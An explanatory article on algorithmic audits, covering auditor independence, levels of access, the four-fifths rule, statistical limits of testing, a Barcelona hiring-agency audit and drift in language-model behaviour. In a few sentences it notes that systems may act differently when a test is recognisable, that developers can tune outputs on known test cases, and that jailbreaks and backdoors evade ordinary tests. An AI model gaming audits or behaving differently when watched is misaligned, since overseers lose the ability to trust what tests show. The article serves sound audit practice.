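# What algorithmic audits can and cannot establish about deployed systems

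## What an algorithmic audit is and who carries one out

In an algorithmic audit, people who did not build an automated system assess it, so that someone has to answer for what it does. Auditors have tested software that screens job applicants, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, recognises faces and recommends videos. The practice grew out of financial auditing, in which accountants examine a company's books on behalf of people who cannot see them, and the audit study of the social sciences. In an audit study, two testers who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the results from many such pairs show whether landlords treat one group worse. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way (Kun, 2025, *Can AI be Accountable?*).

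Algorithmic auditing is a young field, and its terms are used loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who do this work, lists 189 organisations that carry out audits or contribute directly to them. Yet one interviewee, Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, called AI auditing "sort of an aspirational category".

### Three conditions

To decide which of several thousand published papers counted as audits, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) set three conditions in *AI auditing*: the assessment is independent, it has an identified target, and its purpose is accountability. Of the academic papers they searched, 341 met all three conditions.

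Auditors need only be independent of the team that built the system, and may work for the same company. They must audit a specific, named system, ideally one in real use. A substitute is sometimes acceptable. For example, auditors of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, tested the open-source model on which the company had built it. A study of a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. An audit must also serve accountability, which means that the auditors measure the system against stated expectations and intend the result to inform a judgement with consequences. This excludes much academic work on fairness in the abstract.

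The same test can be an audit or not, depending on who runs it and why. An engineer who checks her own hiring model for bias before release has done an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or characterises a system. If a separate risk team runs the same check on that specific product to decide whether the company may sell it, the check is an audit. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes the same distinction and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work.

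*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems work together and found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor was supposed to be.

Some specialists use "audit" more narrowly. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals. By that definition, an inspector who reads the source code is not conducting an audit. Birhane and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging how far to trust a result, because it specifies the auditor's position but not the method.

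### Three kinds of auditor

The three kinds of algorithmic audit differ in the auditor's contractual relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system is being examined. The auditee's own staff carry out first-party audits, outside firms it has hired carry out second-party audits, and people who have no contract with it carry out third-party audits.

First-party auditors can see the most, because they can ask for the code and the data and talk to the engineers. They are also well placed to get a problem fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found. One exception was Amazon, which made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. First-party auditors also risk losing their jobs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Google's dismissal of researchers on its internal AI team who had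 criticised large language models, which were important to the company's plans.

A second-party auditor can examine and publish only what its contract allows. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two contrasting audits of companies that sell candidate-screening software. Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and their co-authors examined the code of pymetrics, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their full method and results at an academic conference. Many researchers in that conference's community then signed an open letter, because pymetrics was advertising a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that its own employees had co-written. The consulting firm ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue required readers of the final report to accept a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the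 results. A second-party auditor can also lose the client. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

Third-party auditors include journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators. Apart from regulators with legal powers, they usually work from whatever they can collect outside the company, and they can publish all of it. The news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that a widely sold score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. But Birhane and colleagues point out that such auditors struggle to get information and, once they publish, face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

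These labels are not standard, and the differences matter most when the auditee hires the auditor. Raji and colleagues, who acknowledge that the terms are unsettled, use "third-party" for a non-profit that Facebook commissioned to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired firm "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee did not hire. Raji and colleagues add that work by journalists and academics, however influential, is not conventionally considered an audit.

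| Source | The auditee's own staff | A firm the auditee hires for the audit | A journalist or academic with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | first-party | third-party | external oversight, not an audit by convention |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |

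The legal term "independent auditor" adds to the confusion because researchers classify these auditors differently. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire independent auditors, whom Birhane and colleagues classify as internal because they have a contract with the company they examine. Cen and Alur classify the independent auditor required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools as external, while *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes audits under the same law as third-party.

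A reader who sees the word "independent" in a statute or press release should check who pays the auditor and who decides what gets published. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. At the highest grade, someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They put most of today's "third-party" algorithmic audits in the second-highest grade.

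### Access, timing and stages

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs, as anyone using a chatbot can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's code or the parameters the model learned in training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes finer distinctions. It uses "grey-box" for partial views, such as the probabilities behind each output, and reserves "white-box" for access to the model itself, including the ability to retrain it slightly and look for dormant capabilities. It classes access to source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as "outside-the-box".

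Researchers disagree, though only in part, about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum, because the evidence is certain to come from the system itself, no trade secrets are exposed, and the same test works on any product, whatever technique its makers used. They accept that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander identify a problem with white-box access too. If the auditee could have altered the logs and files before handing them over, seeing more of them settles little.

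Audits also differ in timing. Before deployment, auditors can test a system on invented cases, including extreme ones, and can prevent harm. After deployment, they can study how the system affected real people, either once in response to an incident, at regular intervals or continuously. Outsiders rarely take part in audits before deployment because, as Diakopoulos notes, someone has to tell them the system exists and then let them in, either by choice or because the law requires it.

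Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit, but caution that not every audit includes all of them. The auditors first identify which harms to test for, perhaps from rejected applicants' complaints. They then choose a standard, which may be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Next, they test the system against that standard. Finally, they report the result to the auditee, a regulator, the public or, inside a company, the legal and engineering teams.

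### A common standard: the four-fifths rule

For hiring tools the usual threshold comes from US employment practice and needs only division. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then

- selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
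- selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.4
- impact ratio for women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, under guidelines from 1978. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly four-fifths. If the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and would count as evidence.

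The guidelines treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers. For example, if an employer selects five of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. An employer can also defend a selection method that has adverse impact by showing that it validly predicts job performance.

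The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, projected for January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, the rule's calculation can still be used to describe outcomes.

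### From a finding to a repair

The last of the four stages is communication, but publishing a ratio does not by itself change a system. A definition of accountability helps show what has to happen next. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about government in the European Union, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a regulator or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also face possible consequences, whether formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because no one in particular has to scrutinise information released to the public.

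In an algorithmic audit, the auditee is the actor, the party being held to account. The auditor is usually closer to the public audit offices that Bovens describes than to a forum with power over the auditee. Those offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so a parliament has to put pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. Kun adapts Bovens's scheme to AI and adds a final step after the sanction, updating the system, which he says discussions of accountability usually leave out. This step should be separate because a company can pay a fine without changing its system.

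Remediation, meaning a change to the system or its use that removes or reduces the problem, depends on five steps. Suppose an audit reports an impact ratio of 0.7 for a hiring tool. First, a forum has to receive the report, which will not happen if it stays under a non-disclosure agreement. Second, the forum has to accept the finding after the auditee has had a chance to dispute the method; Diakopoulos observes that a company has less room to argue when the audit gives it less to criticise. Third, the forum needs power over the company, or influence with someone who has it. Fourth, someone has to alter the tool, restrict its use or withdraw it. Fifth, someone has to test again, because a new version may have the old fault or a different one. Bovens's definition does not include a retest, which is reasonable for a theory about public officials, but without one nobody outside the company knows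 whether the repair worked.

Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the changes the auditors wanted. An audit finding does not oblige anyone to fix the system. The auditor may depend on the organization being audited for money, access or permission to publish. The system may change after the test, making an accurate finding out of date. A test of how a system behaves also does not establish whether anyone should use it.

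## What a set of tests can prove about a system

Suppose an auditor sends a screening tool the same CV many times, changing only the name at the top, and the tool scores it lower whenever the name is a woman's. The auditor has proved that the tool has a fault. If the scores match, the auditor has shown only that those names don't change the score of that CV. Matching scores on a thousand more CVs would make a fault less likely, or confine it to rarer cases, but would not rule it out, because other CVs remain untested. Casper and colleagues state the general rule that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions.

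A failure has to be reproducible because many systems give different answers to the same input, and one odd output may be chance. Even a reproducible failure proves only that the problem exists. To learn how common it is, the auditor needs a sample.

### How many clean tests are enough

An auditor who has seen no failures can still put a ceiling on the failure rate. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a case drawn at random. The probability of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

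- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to Hanley and applied it to samples of more than 30.

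By this formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 clean tests. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. Even then, a tool that scores a million applications a year could get 100 of them wrong. If one of the 30,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 6,300.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and come from real use. Five thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests. Auditors who write their own test cases learn the failure rate for the kinds of cases they write, which may differ from those that users bring. The bound also applies only to the version of the system that was tested and may not hold after an update.

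Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers who see a claim like "the drug was safe" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients, and for how long. The same questions apply to software. An auditor who checks a chatbot's answers only for offensive language will pass answers that are polite but false.

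Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Casper and colleagues note that ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour. Auditors can search for these deliberately, but the results do not show how often the system fails in ordinary use. A low failure rate in ordinary use is also little evidence that the system will withstand an attacker, who will not choose inputs at random.

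### The margin of error on an impact ratio

A disparity between groups is a difference in rates, so one case cannot prove it. Take again the employer who selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. As a description of those 200 people, the ratio is exact. As an estimate of how the employer's tool treats applicants in general, it has a wide margin of error, which statisticians usually calculate on a logarithmic scale:

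- variance of the log ratio: (1 − 0.4)/(100 × 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)/(100 × 0.5) = 0.025
- standard error: √0.025 ≈ 0.158
- 95% interval for the ratio: 0.8 × e^(±1.96 × 0.158), or about 0.59 to 1.09

These numbers are consistent with a tool that selects women at three-fifths of the men's rate, or one that slightly favours women. With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.78 to 0.83. That is strong evidence that the tool selects women less often than men, but it does not show whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths.

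The four-fifths rule produces many false alarms when applied without regard to sample size. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006) simulated hiring and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ. Chance alone can trigger the rule. If an employer selects from two groups of 100 and each person has a 50% chance of being selected, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 11% of the time. If each person's chance is 10%, this happens almost 60% of the time.

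Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of the false alarms in those simulations. But Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several such tests and found that they have little power to detect a real difference in small samples. A small employer's audit can therefore raise a false alarm under the four-fifths rule and miss real discrimination under a significance test.

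Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a fixed threshold misses real gaps in large groups. A ratio of 0.85 among tens of thousands of applicants is very unlikely to be chance, yet it passes. Ferrara proposes choosing the statistical test according to the size of the group and calculating the smallest disparity that the test could detect in that group. Ferrara calls the range below that size a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to detect unfairness. If an audit report listed this minimum for each group, readers could tell whether a pass meant that the test found no disparity of a given size or that it had too little data to find one.

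### Too many groups to check

A tool can pass separate tests for sex and race and still treat some combination of the two very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. A population is split evenly between men and women and, independently, between Black and white people. A tool accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so both tests show equal acceptance rates.

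Auditors can address this by checking the combinations, but their number grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes, the number of combinations is 2^d: 8 for three attributes, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over 1,024 groups, each group would have about ten people, far too few for a useful interval.

Kearns and colleagues largely avoid the sampling problem by weighting groups by size. They multiply the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points scores 0.002, while a group of 30% with a gap of 2 points scores 0.006. With this weighting, the sample has to grow only in proportion to the number of attributes. But the weighting also makes the audit least sensitive to harm in small groups, which are often the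 reason for looking at combinations of attributes.

The auditor also has to decide in advance which kinds of groups to consider because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect tool is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

The harder problem is computation. A computer can check a short list of groups one by one, but when there are too many groups to list, the auditor needs an algorithm that finds the worst-treated group without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that this task is equivalent to a known machine learning problem called weak agnostic learning, which means finding a simple rule that predicts better than chance in data that may fit no rule exactly. If a tool treats some group unusually, knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict the tool's decisions, so a search for an unfairly treated group is a search for a predictive rule.

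Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which theorists had already shown to be hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem covers groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as "female and disabled and over 50", and groups defined by a weighted score above a cut-off.

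This result concerns the worst case, and real populations might be easier to audit, but later work found that the difficulty remains under some simple distributions. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved that auditing groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted score stays hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the proof to a simpler family in which the cut-off is always zero. Every group in that family contains exactly half the population, so the difficulty does not come from small groups. Their proof assumes that the Learning With Errors problem is hard. The problem is to tell noisy equations that share a hidden solution from purely random ones. Researchers widely believe it is hard, but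 nobody has proved it.

An audit can still cover sex and a handful of ethnic categories, which fit on a short list. For larger families of groups, auditors can use methods that often work but carry no guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained a model that was approximately fair to all the groups they had defined. Anyone can confirm a group found this way by counting, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

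### What deeper access adds

Some of these limits come from black-box access. The table, which draws on Casper and colleagues, shows what further access adds and what it leaves unresolved.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets and search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures | Inputs nobody tried; the cause of a failure |
| Grey-box | Use partial views, such as output probabilities, to guide the search | Much the same, after a better search |
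| White-box | Calculate inputs likely to cause failures, study the model's internal representations, retrain it to look for dormant capabilities | Whatever current tools cannot interpret; how people use the outputs |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documentation and earlier test results | Whether the documents are complete; how the finished model behaves |

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor who has it can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to choose inputs that are more likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also change the model's internal representations directly, which sometimes exposes faults that are hard to trigger through inputs alone.

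White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and compare them. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to read the user's politics from the chatbot's internal state. If the second program fails, the chatbot probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot cater to them. Such a failure is better evidence than many matching answers, but it could also mean that the second program was not good enough. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect, and wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible to understand in detail how the most advanced models work.

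Documents help auditors decide what to test. If they show that the people who rated a model's answers during training were unrepresentative, an auditor knows which social biases to look for. They can also show whether the developer already knew about a problem, which no test of the model can show.

Audit results also depend on help from the developer's engineers. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic, an AI developer, on an audit of its models by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. After reading METR's final report, Anthropic realised that its staff could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about METR's approach. A clean result from such an audit partly reflects how skilled the auditors were at drawing out what the model can do. More help from the developer would improve the tests, but Casper and colleagues warn that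 it could also compromise the auditor's independence.

Diakopoulos argues that an auditor's access should match the question. More access does not always help answer it. An auditor needs a language model's parameters to find out whether its safeguards survive retraining. If the question is whether an employer's hiring process disadvantages women, records of who applied and who was selected are much more useful than the parameters.

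Black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice only if the test inputs resemble real ones and the auditor reaches the same version of the system that customers use. The system or its operator may also behave differently when a test is recognisable. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they argue, as part of their case for black-box access, that the results are certain to be faithful to real behaviour.

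Even a well-measured disparity may have more than one explanation. A tool may rank women lower because fewer of the women in the pool have a qualification that the job requires. Ferrara's thesis includes a method that removes the influence of such job-related features from a ranking and tests whether a link with sex remains. Matching overall rates can also hide unequal treatment, because a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel. To detect this, Ferrara and co-authors train a second model to predict a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision. If its predictions are better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. Auditors should be careful with that conclusion, because a legitimate difference in qualifications between the groups could produce the same result.

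### The model and the system in use

An audit of a model may reveal little about the process in which people use it. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) compares such an audit to testing a coin for bias. Statisticians have found it difficult to make a coin that is biased when flipped normally, but a person can learn to flip a fair coin unfairly, and an auditor who examines only the coin will miss this. Geiger and colleagues also point out that HireVue commissioned an audit that found no bias, but the company had kept its most controversial features, including facial analysis, out of it.

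The customer's settings can matter as much as the model. Suppose a vendor tests a scoring tool at a cut-off of 50, which 60 of 100 men and 57 of 100 women pass. The impact ratio is 0.95. If an employer with many applicants uses the same model with a cut-off of 80, 20 of the same 100 men and 12 of the same 100 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.6.

Earlier filters matter because the ratios for successive stages multiply. If women pass a keyword filter at 0.9 times the men's rate, and then pass a scoring tool at 0.85 times the men's rate, the combined ratio is 0.765, so the two stages together fail the four-fifths rule even though each meets it separately. A recruiter who then chooses freely among the remaining candidates can widen the gap or close it.

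An auditor may need access to more than one company to cover all this because, as Diakopoulos notes, the organisation that uses a system often relies on a model that another organisation built.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit that followed candidates through almost all of such a process. The audit, published in August 2026, examined Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an auditing organisation, and the European Union funded the research.

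An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the matching profiles, and the employer interviews those candidates and decides whom to hire. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks people.

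The auditors used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. They compared the candidate pool with official labour-force statistics and calculated impact ratios between groups as candidates moved through the process. They repeated the comparison within salary bands, contract types, sectors and age groups.

In total, the outcome looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates varied with the kind of job:

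| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women's rate was less than four-fifths of men's in mid-salary and full-time jobs, and among candidates aged 46 to 55. The jobs matched to women offered a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average, and the minimum was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at little more than half the rate of Spanish candidates. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data, though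 Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that this may be a flaw in the dataset.

The fair total is hard to compare with the unfair parts because the total counts people hired, while the figures in the table count people shortlisted. The agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the more reassuring total is based on weaker records. The auditors' tests probably also overstate statistical significance, because they treat every record as independent even though the same person can appear in many. The gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs are still unlikely to be due to chance, because both the gaps and the groups are large, but the results for small groups should be interpreted more cautiously.

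For example, Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded none of its 285 non-binary candidates to employers. By the 3/n formula, zero in 285 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The rate for Spanish candidates was only 0.518%, so the zero does not prove that non-binary candidates were forwarded at a lower rate. The shortlisting rates are stronger evidence, at 3.51% for non-binary candidates and 11.89% for men, although the 3.51% represents only about ten people. The paper also contains an apparent error, since it reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU were forwarded to employers, which would be about a fifth of one person.

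The audit could not establish what caused the disparities. They may come from the mix of candidates, TalentClue's matching or the analysts' choices, and Galdón-Clavell says the available data cannot separate these causes. The dataset contained nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not give a gender. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also did not keep the analysts' search keywords, their reasons for rejecting people, or any information about the candidates the search left out.

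White-box access to TalentClue would have filled only one of these gaps. Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations document the search terms their analysts use, and that public agencies refuse to buy such a system unless the vendor provides enough information for an independent assessment.

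## Repeated audits and how their findings go out of date

The Barcelona audit came out almost four years after the last records it used. Its figures could all be correct and still not describe the agency today, which may have different analysts, vacancies and software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it accurately describes the audited system.

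An audit result can go out of date in three ways. In version drift, a provider changes how it serves a model, perhaps by adding a safety filter, while the name still refers to the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces or retires the model, or redirects requests to a different one. A result can also go out of date when the system stays the same but is used on a different group of people.

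### When the applicants change

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of applicants who hold a certain credential and 20% of the rest. If half the men and half the women hold it, both groups have the same selection rate:

- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4
- impact ratio: 0.4 / 0.4 = 1

The employer then starts advertising in new places, and only a quarter of the women who apply hold the credential:

- selection rate for women: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3
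- impact ratio for women: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

The code is unchanged, and the tool would score any given applicant as it did before, but it now fails the four-fifths rule, which happens once the women's share drops below 30%. An auditor who sent in pairs of matching CVs would not detect the change, because it shows up only in the employer's own records.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for this effect in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. Without updating the models, they compared their performance for Black and white patients and for women and men every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.7 million operations. Over the decade, the share of operations on women rose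 from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The gaps in the models' performance between groups also changed.

Davis and colleagues kept a second copy of each model, which they adjusted whenever its predictions drifted away from actual outcomes. The copy of the readmission model needed six adjustments. The adjustments sometimes narrowed a gap between groups and sometimes widened it, because the method measured accuracy only across all patients together. The results by sex are less certain because women made up under a tenth of the patients. The researchers also compared many measures without fully correcting for their number, and they call the study exploratory. They had built the models themselves, so this was an evaluation rather than an audit, but an auditor's figures would have gone out of date in the same way.

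### The argument over GPT-4

The best-known early evidence that a commercial language model had changed came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first version of the paper reported a steep fall in accuracy on one task, judging whether a number was prime, and some news outlets asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether the model was getting better or worse in general.

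In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost a capability.

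Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labelled almost every number composite and had stopped writing out its reasoning, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. This does not refute the objection, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only those as composite, and called everything else prime, would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts.

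The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less for an audit than it did in that argument, because an audit measures what a system does. Its result goes out of date when the system's behaviour changes, even if a different prompt could restore the old behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that products built on a model may break when its behaviour shifts. However, the two versions had separate dated names, so the comparison shows what happens when one version replaces another, but not that a model changed while its dated name stayed the same.

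### One audit, three times

Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, tested that possibility with an audit repeated over 13 months. Each prompt told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a start-up, decide whether to invest and, if so, name an amount in euros. The main pitch was for a language-learning tool. For each pitch, the prompts differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini used 36 names, chosen to signal gender and one of six origins, and six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Combining the names and universities gave 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times per pitch, which took 5,400 calls per model for each pitch.

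| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
| Total | | | 248,400 |

By the second wave, Facchini could re-audit only one of the four original models. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash the next day. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the first wave, had withdrawn it from its standard service on 14 May. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under its dated name, but in October it announced it would shut the model down in January 2027.

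For GPT-4.1, Facchini estimated nine effects on the amount invested. The table gives five of them as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
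| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects showed that the pattern had changed between the first two waves (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would occur in about one in 200 such comparisons. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both waves, so they cannot explain the change.

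The evidence is limited because the 10,800 calls used only 36 names, and Facchini wanted results that would hold for other names. At the level of names, no single effect had changed significantly after Facchini corrected for testing nine effects. The data therefore support the claim that the pattern changed, but don't show which bias changed. The joint test may also overstate the significance of the change, because the standard formula tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few names. Facchini reports a more careful method, a bootstrap, for the single effects but not for the joint test.

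In the first wave, Facchini's software did not log which version of the model had answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so only the saved code shows that the 2025 answers came from GPT-4.1. Even with a complete log, the outputs could not show whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or had substituted another without saying so. Facchini developed the theory and the hypotheses about drift after collecting the first two waves, and therefore describes those results as consistent with the theory rather than as confirming it.

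Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clearer change in only five weeks, while its name stayed the same. Its elite-university effect rose from 0.71 in September 2026 to 0.88 in October, and the difference survived correction at the level of names. Facchini reran each model only once and therefore cannot say whether the rise was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

The retired models' successors also favoured elite graduates, but DeepSeek's did so differently. The old DeepSeek model funded elite graduates slightly more often than other founders and gave them much more money. Its successor funded them far more often but gave them only a little more when it invested.

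| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Average amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
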